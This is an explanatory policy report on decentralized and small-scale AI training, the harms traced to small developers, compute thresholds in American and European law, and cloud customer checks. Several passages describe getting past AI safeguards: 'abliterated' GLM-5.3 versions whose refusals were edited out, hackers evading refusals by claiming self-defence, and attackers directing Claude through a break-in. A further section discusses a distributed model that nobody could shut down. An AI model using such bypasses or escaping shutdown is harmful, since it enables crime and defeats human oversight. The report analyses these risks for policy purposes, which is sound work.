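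The Covenant run instead used software called Gauntlet to measure how much each participant's update improved the model on small samples of data. Gauntlet also checked that the update helped more with the data assigned to that participant than with other data, which made it harder to copy someone else's work. These checks were enough for a run that accepted at most 20 contributions per round, but nobody has shown that they work with many thousands of participants.

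The operator must also offer contributors a better deal than they can get elsewhere. In late 2026, the owner of an H100 could rent it out for about $3 an hour, so the operator has to pay a similar amount, attract volunteers or find chips that would otherwise sit idle. The chip shortage of 2026 probably left fewer chips idle.

Pooled training could matter even if it doesn't produce frontier models. If companies stopped publishing strong open-weight models, small groups could still train new ones by pooling their computers.

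### Who controls a pooled run?

The Pluralis-8B training run was open to the public, but the company Pluralis set the terms. Contributors needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory and a fast connection, and the run had room for only about 60 of them at a time. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, but only 208 were ever admitted, mostly because the run was full. Pluralis chose the data and the model's design. Its admission software gave each machine a short-lived digital pass, and the company could remove a machine by refusing to renew its pass.

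Pluralis also supplied and ran 44 of the roughly 104 machines in use at any one time, including all those for the first and last stages, so it could have stopped the run by switching those off. It had machines at every stage, so it could also have put the whole model together, although Avraham and colleagues describe a system in which no single party ever has the full set of weights.

The Covenant run had a different weak point, its dependence on the Bittensor blockchain network to coordinate and reward contributors. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control and suspending payments to the company's projects, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves denied some of the other accusations, saying in index.vn's *Covenant AI exits Bittensor over governance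 concerns* that he only temporarily removed the team's ability to delete posts and that he sold less than 1% of what he had invested in its projects. If Dare's account is right, one person had a great deal of power over a run that was supposed to have no central controller.

In both cases, a government that wanted to stop the training could have approached an identifiable company. But Covenant AI has published the weights of Covenant-72B, so the finished model, like any other open-weight model, cannot be recalled.

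### Would joint ownership make AI safer?

Long, who works at Pluralis, proposes going beyond today's pooled runs with Protocol Learning, in which contributors would own shares of a model in proportion to the computing power they supplied. The weights would stay scattered across their machines, and users would pay the network for access. Nobody could extract a complete copy without using more computation than it would take to train the model again. If copying were easier, someone could run the finished model more cheaply in a data centre and leave the contributors with nothing.

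Long argues that this would lower the overall risk from advanced AI. Companies now race one another and keep their methods secret, and most countries can only buy what those companies sell. If a pool could gather more computing power than any company, developers would do better by co-operating than by racing, and smaller countries could own part of a leading model. The training data and methods would be public, so users could check for tampering. Nobody would hold all the weights, so a criminal could not privately retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as people can with open-weight models.

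The last of these benefits is the most distinctive, but it depends on a form of protection that no large public run has demonstrated. That protection would also prevent outside researchers from studying the full weights, and allowing such study is one of the main benefits of open models. The argument about racing depends on pools outgrowing the largest companies, and the runs so far give little sign of that. Shares based on computing power would give the most influence to whoever owned the most chips.

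Long overstates the value of transparency by claiming it would entirely remove the risk of hidden dangerous behaviour. Developers often cannot predict what a model will learn, even when they know all its training data. Open participation also lets malicious contributors try to corrupt the model during training. Pluralis checked that contributors were running unmodified software partly for this reason.

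### The "no-off" problem

Long accepts that joint ownership would create a serious new danger. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, but a model spread across a network would keep working as long as enough participants stayed online. To stop it, nearly all of them would have to give up the income they earn from it at about the same time, and newcomers would have to resist taking their places. Long calls this the "no-off" problem and considers it the greatest long-term risk of the approach.

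Governments might be able to sabotage a dangerous training run by joining it repeatedly and sending bad corrections. But operators need strong defences against this kind of attack, and better checks on contributors' work would also make government sabotage less effective. Sabotage would not stop a model that had already finished training. Long suggests that physically disrupting communications might then be the only option.

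Ordinary open-weight models raise a milder version of the problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out that nobody can recall the weights, but running a powerful model for many users still takes specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres where authorities can intervene. A network that could run such a model on scattered private machines would remove that option. The paper's accompanying slides label the prospect of AI that nobody can shut down "speculative". It would require a network that has no operator, protects the weights from being copied and pays enough participants to run a powerful model. No pooled project has yet combined all three.

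## What harm have small developers caused so far?

People who adapt image models at home have already done serious harm by making it easy to produce sexual pictures of real people. There is good evidence that criminals are trying to use modified open-weight models for computer crime, but little evidence that they have done much damage with them. For biological weapons and other means of mass killing, the evidence about modified models comes almost entirely from tests.

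### Sexual deepfakes of real people

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. A general image model may draw a film star well, but its training data includes few pictures of most private individuals. Someone can make convincing deepfakes of a particular person by fine-tuning a model on photographs of that person.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed the public descriptions and statistics of thousands of models on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. It found almost 35,000 model variants made to depict identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Of these variants, 96% targeted women, who ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

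The makers often used LoRA, the same cheap fine-tuning method used for language models. It took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have.

The study counted models and downloads, so it does not show how many images were made or how many people were victims. Many descriptions signalled that the model was for sexual images, but some users may have made harmless ones. The count also excludes models that their makers kept private. In May 2025, Civitai promised to remove all deepfake models of identifiable people, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). Removing models from the site does not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

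### Child abuse imagery

The best figures on AI-generated child abuse imagery come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. Its analysts assess whether reported images and videos are illegal and whether AI made them. In 2025, they identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, 14% more than the year before (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, they found 6,310 still images, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

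| Period | Still images | Videos | Reports containing such material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 | 193 |
| 2025 | about 4,500 | 3,443 | 491 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not in the new figures | not in the new figures |

The video counts come from Fortune's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*, and the report counts from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Based on a 2024 figure calculated from the other totals, still images appear to have fallen by about a third in 2025, while videos rose sharply. The 40% rise in 2026 is therefore measured against a low year, but at the current pace the 2026 total would still be far above the 2024 total.

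The AI videos were also more extreme. According to Jacques (2026), *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 65% of them fell into category A, the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of the others.

These figures are a poor estimate of the total amount of such material, because the IWF can count only what it finds. *Infinite violations* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that investigators find it increasingly hard to tell AI images from photographs, so the count may miss some fakes. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* points out that one offender can generate a large set of pictures of the same child, so the number of images doesn't show how many children are depicted.

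The totals also do not separate images made with privately modified models from those made with commercial services, so the share due to small developers is unknown. Some clearly came from commercial services, since the IWF also found this material on AI companion sites and in adverts on mainstream social media.

Children are also reporting suspected fake sexual images of themselves. A British service that helps under-18s get such images taken down received 420 of these reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of the images may have been made by ordinary photo editing.

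### Fraud and hacking

Most documented criminal use of AI involves closed models accessed through a company's servers. Saxe cites two Anthropic reports of attackers who directed Claude through the stages of a break-in, including what Anthropic called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert concluded in October 2026 that, based on public information, most existing attacks involved closed models.

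Criminals have shown interest in models they can run themselves. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) reports that in early 2025, sellers on darknet forums offered Xanthorox AI, a system designed for hacking and for use on private machines. A week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its refusals. Claiming to be protecting one's own company was sometimes enough, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

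Within days of GLM-5.3's release, several other developers had published "abliterated" versions, whose weights they had edited to suppress refusals. Anthropic repeated the process for about $4,400 in computing time. Blanco reports that this cut refusals on one set of harmful requests from over 90% to about 3%, with almost no loss of ability. The published versions show that small developers quickly strip safeguards from strong models, but they don't show that anyone has used the modified models in a crime.

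Jason Baker, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs in circulation "just aren't that good right now". He thinks few criminals have the skill to use AI on a large scale, however much they want to.

It is hard to tell how far criminals really prefer closed models, because those are the models that companies monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic can report on the abusers they catch, but nobody monitors a criminal's private copy of GLM-5.3, and De Gregorio notes that investigators would struggle to trace an attack back to a particular open-weight model. Still, criminals probably did prefer closed models to some extent. Saxe calls GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model widely accepted as able to carry out long tasks by itself, so ambitious attackers had good reason to risk using a monitored service until mid-2026 and have much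 less reason now.

### Why has GLM-5.3 not caused a disaster?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. In late August, Z.ai made available to everyone a model that built exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test.

On 6 October, Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". About 40 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert argued that people who warned of crippled infrastructure had made a falsifiable prediction, and that it looked likely to be wrong. He thought that even a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have left the world "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in kind.

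Two weeks later, software companies disclosed a run of critical flaws that people named "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisited the argument on 30 October. Lambert largely stood by it but wrote "I'm nervous about it", and he conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive scramble to repair the world's software. He gave little weight to a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance because such exchanges have a long history of break-ins.

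The lack of attributed attacks is poor evidence that releasing a model like GLM-5.3 does no harm. GLM-5.3 could have helped with hundreds of ordinary thefts without anyone knowing, since the victims see only the break-in. Forty days is also a short time for criminals to set up a very large model, build tools around it and carry out an attack, and some victims take months to discover an intruder. But people would have noticed an attack that shut down hospitals or banks across a country, whichever model was responsible. Lambert's observation is therefore fairly good evidence that releasing such a model does not cause immediate collapse.

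The October disclosures included PHP2Shell, a flaw in the programming language PHP, and a flaw in GitLab, a service for storing computer code. Lambert cited a Wall Street Journal report that emergency security teams were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working. He said the chaos had so far reached only those who run large digital products, though he thought that could change. By early December, the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for about 14 weeks, and some intruders go unnoticed for longer than that.

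Harm could also build up more slowly. Lambert describes an exponential rise in known software flaws and expects it to take a long time to level off. If attackers keep exploiting the same share of them, the number of exploited flaws will rise just as fast. Both closed and open-weight models may be contributing, but we can't separate their effects using a count of flaws.

### Terrorism and mass-casualty weapons

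Some armed groups already use AI. For a Cambridge study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival Nigerian jihadist group. Ingram's *The handler was the app* retells one episode from the study. Boko Haram's fighters kept dying in the trenches around army bases, so a commander asked an AI chatbot how to jump the trenches on motorbikes. The group followed its advice and captured a base. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (December 2026), Juelich wrote that Boko Haram had built AI into its combat and daily operations.

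This case involved real harm, but it has little to do with small developers, because nobody needs a modified model to get advice on motorbike jumps. The same is true of many attempts to cause harm. In late August, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that the teenager had used AI to plan it, according to ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026). Police have released few details, so it is unclear whether the AI was any help. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use whatever tools are at hand, especially for propaganda, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

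Tests give more cause for concern. Tech Against Terrorism tested whether leading closed and open-weight models would help a terrorist, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). But a model that agrees to help may still give useless advice. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a model's ability sets the upper limit of the threat, and its willingness determines how much of that ability a terrorist can use. Removing safeguards changes a model's willingness but not its ability.

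The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), which Juelich co-wrote, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a much worse cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work backwards to the causes. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur. Pazzanese's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports the paper's warning that companies must act now.

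Falsifiable predictions are valuable in a debate where people seldom make claims that could be proven wrong. But predictions about how an attack would happen are hard to score until one has happened. Several years without an attack would not refute them, and they don't show how likely such an attack is.

### What a model adds, and what it leaves to the attacker

To estimate a model's marginal risk, researchers can compare the expected harm with and without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a formula for the expected harm:

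risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attacks people attempt in a year, P is the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and H is the harm from a successful attack. P is the product of the chances of success at each stage. Suppose an attack has five stages and an attacker has a 20% chance at each:

no help: 0.2^5 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100

perfect help with one stage: 1 × 0.2^4 = 0.0016, or about 1 in 600

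modest help with every stage, which raises each chance to 40%: 0.4^5 ≈ 0.01, or about 1 in 100

The numbers are invented, but they show why both sides of the debate can sound right. Perfect advice on one stage makes success five times as likely, but the attacker still nearly always fails. A model that helps a little with every stage is much more dangerous. Under the formula, a model could also raise the risk by encouraging more people to try.

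In a biological attack, a language model helps most with choosing an agent and making a plan. The attacker then has to obtain the organism, keep it alive, produce enough of it and spread it, without poisoning anyone in the group or attracting the police. Several of these stages depend on materials or on practical skill that people learn mainly by doing. Removing a model's refusals does not enable it to carry out these stages.

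Researchers disagree about how valuable AI's help with the remaining stages is. Mouton, Lucas and Guest found in 2024 that access to a language model did not significantly improve people's plans for a biological attack. In December 2025, Brent and McKelvey concluded that current models do increase the risk of biological weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that the two RAND studies used different methods and measured different outcomes, so the later one does not simply overturn the earlier. Models had also improved a great deal between the two studies. The same paper cites a warning that AI could help people work out why an experiment failed, which would begin to replace practical experience.

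Specialised biological models might help with other stages. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) divides a biological attack into seven steps and judges that a protein model could make four of them easier, including designing and building the agent. This judgement is not based on an experiment, and the steps may become only slightly easier. Still, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that automated laboratories and DNA synthesis are turning some physical obstacles into information problems, which AI can help to solve.

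Hackers face fewer physical obstacles, but they too need more than a model. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. Lambert notes that a criminal would still have to get the right people to visit the page. The criminal would then have to find something worth stealing, turn it into money and avoid arrest. Saxe describes a trade in stolen access and payment services, so criminals can buy some of this help, but they need money and contacts to do so. Boko Haram also had to do most of the work itself. Its mechanics tuned the motorbikes, and its riders practised over trenches filled with broken glass and fire until they could cross without falling in.

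Marginal risk also helps separate a small developer's contribution from that of the company that released the model. If someone publishes a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, most of the added ability came from Z.ai, which released the original. The first person to publish such a version saves others some money and effort, but the tenth adds almost nothing because anyone who wants one can already get one.

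Small developers add much more to the harm from sexual deepfakes, because fine-tuning lets an image model produce a good likeness of a private individual, which the original model cannot do. The photographs needed are often on social media, a gaming computer is powerful enough, and the person pictured cannot stop anyone from making the deepfakes.

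## Whom do compute thresholds cover?

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The American and European thresholds cover almost no one who adapts a downloaded model, and they also exclude some very capable models from large companies. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below the main American threshold.

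### A cheap first filter

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, defends thresholds as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. Testing for dangerous abilities requires expert staff and can't begin until there is a model to test. Exceeding the threshold does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. Training a model that large costs millions of dollars, so small companies, universities and individual researchers stay below the threshold and have no obligations under it.

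The article argues in part that large models can develop abilities their makers didn't expect. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, but versions trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP could. If abilities can appear this suddenly, regulators have reason to examine the largest models before knowing what to look for. Some researchers think these jumps appear only because the tests use all-or-nothing scoring. The article responds that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

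This reasoning suits a company that trains a new model from scratch, but not a developer who fine-tunes a downloaded one.

### The American lines

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first working compute threshold, set generally at 10^26 FLOP. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes the order's basic aim as getting OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government about their plans, and a crude number was good enough for that.

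California adopted the same 10^26 line in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any developer above the line must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its intended uses and restrictions. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

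The revenue test makes little difference to small developers, because renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $210 million. It mainly helps start-ups that have raised a lot of money but have little revenue.

Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, they excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

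Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with the same 10^26 threshold and a $500 million revenue test. The Act's duties take effect on 1 January 2027.

Congress may override both laws. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed to pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would base a developer's duties on its size. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that this bill and a rival draft from Anthropic would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Neither proposal had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state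 laws to outlast November's midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible.

### The European lines

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The provider can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users.

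The Commission uses a lower threshold to identify general-purpose models. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The provider of a qualifying model must write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

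Open-source developers get a partial exemption. They do not have to write the documentation or inform other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and basic information about the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Many open-weight models do not qualify because their licences forbid commercial use or exclude companies with many users. The exemption also does not cover models that count as posing systemic risk.

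Here is how some of the projects from earlier sections compare with the two European lines:

| Project | Training FLOP | Above 10^23? | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 fine-tuning job | 1.9 × 10^19 | No | 0.0002% |
| nanochat | 4 × 10^19 | No | 0.0004% |
| Evo | 1.3 × 10^22 | No | 0.1% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | Yes | 5% |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | Yes | 13% |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | 22% |
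| GLM-5 (pre-training only) | 6.5 × 10^24 | Yes | 65% |

The lower threshold covers a few small developers. Arcee was still small when it trained Trinity Large, and a company in that position must meet at least the copyright policy and data summary requirements if it offers its model in Europe. These duties are modest for a project that costs millions of dollars. Evo 2 is also above the threshold, but it produces DNA sequences, which are not on the Commission's list of outputs.

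The last row matters most for cyberattacks because GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open-weight model of September 2026, belongs to the GLM-5 series. If its pre-training was about as large as GLM-5's, it may fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Z.ai's later training could have pushed it over, because the EU total includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Z.ai has not published the figure.

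### When somebody fine-tunes an open model

Most small developers start from a downloaded model, so they need to know whether they take on its maker's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

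DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the line for someone modifying it is:

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

This threshold is about 57,000 times the compute used in the $100 fine-tuning job, and reaching it would cost at least $2.3 million at late-2026 rental prices. A modifier who exceeds it has to document only the changes, not the whole model. The Commission expected few modifiers to exceed it at first.

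The test is stricter when the modifier does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it. The limit is then a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model. A start-up could reach that for about $70,000. But makers of open-weight models usually publish the number of parameters and training tokens, which is enough for an estimate.

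The one-third rule would also miss important changes. For a model with GLM-5's pre-training, the threshold is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The earlier estimate for 100,000 attempts at long tasks, the kind of training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 700 times less. An outside group could therefore more than double a model's score at building exploits and stay far below the threshold. Removing the model's refusals takes even less compute. If the Commission found out about such changes, it could still treat the group as a provider, because the one-third figure is only an indication and the underlying test concerns abilities and risk.

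California's SB 53 is harder to interpret on this point. Its 10^26 threshold counts computation from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Summaries such as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* repeat this cumulative count without specifying whose computation it includes. Taken alone, the clause could make a hobbyist who fine-tunes an existing model the developer of a frontier model. If the original training run took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the total exceeds the threshold however little the hobbyist adds.

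The law's definition of a frontier developer, however, seems to exclude the hobbyist. It covers a person who trains a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the hobbyist has used almost none. This seems the better reading. The cumulative clause would still serve a sensible purpose, because it would stop a large company from restarting the count whenever it builds a new version on its own older model. This reading also fits the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A lawyer could still argue that the computation "used" includes the original training run, because the next clause says to count it.

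If the original training compute did count toward the hobbyist's total, the hobbyist would only have to publish a short report and report serious incidents, because the heavier duties depend on revenue. The question arises only for open-weight models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is about 15 times the estimated training compute of GLM-5.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was clearer about people who modify existing models. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and as a derivative of the original otherwise.

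SB 53 requires a large developer to assess the catastrophic risks before publishing the original weights of a frontier model, because the law counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as "deploying" it.

### Do the lines still catch the most capable models?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues against compute thresholds because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and better data, fine-tuning and tools can add ability with little extra training. No one can reliably predict the scale at which a particular ability will appear.

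The Institute for Law and AI's article accepts much of this but reaches the opposite conclusion. Hooker treats unpredictability as a reason to distrust any fixed threshold, while the article treats it as a reason to check every very large model. Both can be right, because a poor measure of danger may still be a useful way to choose which models to test. But the threshold has to exempt harmless models and catch most of the dangerous ones, and Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt on whether a threshold of 10^26 operations still catches enough of them.

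Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records for ability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the totals include reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP.

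Replying to that post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" means the largest Claude models could have used more. He supposed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods were three times as efficient. Matching that model with the newer methods would still take about 10^26 FLOP. These figures are guesses, but they show why the disclosure does not prove that the very best models now fall below the threshold.

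SB 53 can miss important models. It requires reports only on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, even when the developer is a large company. As the law is worded, Anthropic could have released a model that advanced the frontier without having to report on it.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, has likewise said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes it trains more efficiently, though he cannot see their figures.

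### Cheaper training, longer reasoning and copied skills

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so more capable models fall below the threshold. Cheaper chips let more companies afford training runs above it. Ball argues that no single number can solve both problems. Raising the threshold spares start-ups but also exempts more capable models. Ball notes that models with eight billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important tests within 18 months.

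A second test, based on cost or revenue, can solve the problem for start-ups. Later versions of SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. Neither test helps with capable models that are cheap to train. Covering those models requires repeatedly lowering the compute threshold. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without new legislation, but California would have to pass a new law.

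Lowering the compute threshold also draws objections. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses 10^25 FLOP, and the investor David Sacks objected in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The word "eventually" matters because a training run of that size still costs at least $21 million. Arcee's Trinity Large used about an eighth of that computation, but the company's new funding could plausibly take its next model over the threshold. A revenue test like California's would exempt such a company from the strictest rules, so Sacks's objection is stronger against a threshold based on compute alone than against one limited to large developers.

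Reasoning weakens the link between pre-training and ability. Radar Digital reports figures from Kaplan's post in which Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of ability. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite its better pre-training result. The companies used different data and test set-ups, so comparisons between them are rough.

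The European and Californian totals do include the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. They leave out the reasoning a model does for its users. Each token a model produces takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 100-million-token attack with GLM-5.3 would use:

2 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP

That is less than half the computation in the $100 fine-tuning job, and an attacker can repeat it as often as money allows. Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that testers can give any model above the threshold plenty of time to reason, but this doesn't help with models below it.

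Distillation creates a similar gap, because the developer benefits from a stronger model's training without doing that training itself. The EU's total includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, but a model of GLM-5.3's size needs only about 8 × 10^19 FLOP to generate a billion tokens. The far larger amount used to train the stronger model does not seem to count.

New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which treated a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the copy cost more than $5 million to make. That would have covered a company copying a rival's best model, but not the 2025 projects that distilled reasoning skills for a few hundred dollars.

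Lowering the compute threshold would not be a sensible way to cover small developers. A threshold low enough to cover the $100 fine-tuning job would also cover nanochat. Regulators would receive reports from students and hobbyists all over the world, and almost none would concern a dangerous model.

### Rules for companies and tests of ability

Some critics would regulate the company instead of the model. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A company's yearly spending on AI research and development could determine whether it is covered. The duties would then apply to its conduct as a whole, including how it protects its model weights and what it does with unreleased models.

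Such a rule would deal well with the problem that Kaplan's figures reveal, because a company could not escape its duties by training a strong model cheaply. SB 53 goes only part of the way, since it takes revenue into account but still applies its duties to models above 10^26 FLOP. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also want to concentrate on the largest developers. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on only a "handful of companies".

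An entity-based rule would exempt small developers by design, but it might also exempt some companies whose models those developers depend on. Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3, earned only about a fifth of California's revenue limit in 2025. A limit based on research spending might cover Z.ai, depending on where legislators set it.

A law could instead apply to any model that passes a test of dangerous ability, such as building working exploits, regardless of who made it. Such a test measures danger more directly than computation or revenue does, and it is the only one of these approaches that could in principle cover a small developer's model. McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's abilities and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of the training run.

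It is hard to decide who must run the tests. At the prices AISI used, ten long attempts on one simulated network with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460, several times the price of a small fine-tuning job. A proper evaluation needs many such tests and people who can interpret them. Testing every derivative on Hugging Face would be wasteful, since many are only compressed copies. A regulator could test the original models and a sample of popular derivatives, but this would miss anything a developer keeps private.

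California's legislature warned in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The Department of Technology's yearly review is unlikely to extend the law to such models, because the law directs the department to keep the definitions aimed at frontier models and well-resourced developers.

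## Can cloud companies check who is training what?

A cloud company knows who pays for its chips and how long they run, but it usually can't see what the customer is training. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a seller to verify its customers' identities, could help a government find a frontier training run but would rarely identify a small developer's fine-tuning job. As of December 2026, the United States appears to have no general KYC rule for cloud companies. The customer checks it does impose are meant to keep advanced chips from China and a few other countries.

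### A scheme for very large customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies check any customer who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. The customer would name its directors and owners and say in general terms what the computing power was for. The cloud company would verify the names against official registries, keep records, and watch for changes in how the customer used the chips. It would also report customers who showed warning signs defined by the government, such as unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than leading models need.

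The government could order the cloud company to cut a customer off, even in the middle of a job. This is an advantage of controlling rented chips over controlling sales, because a government cannot take back a chip after export.

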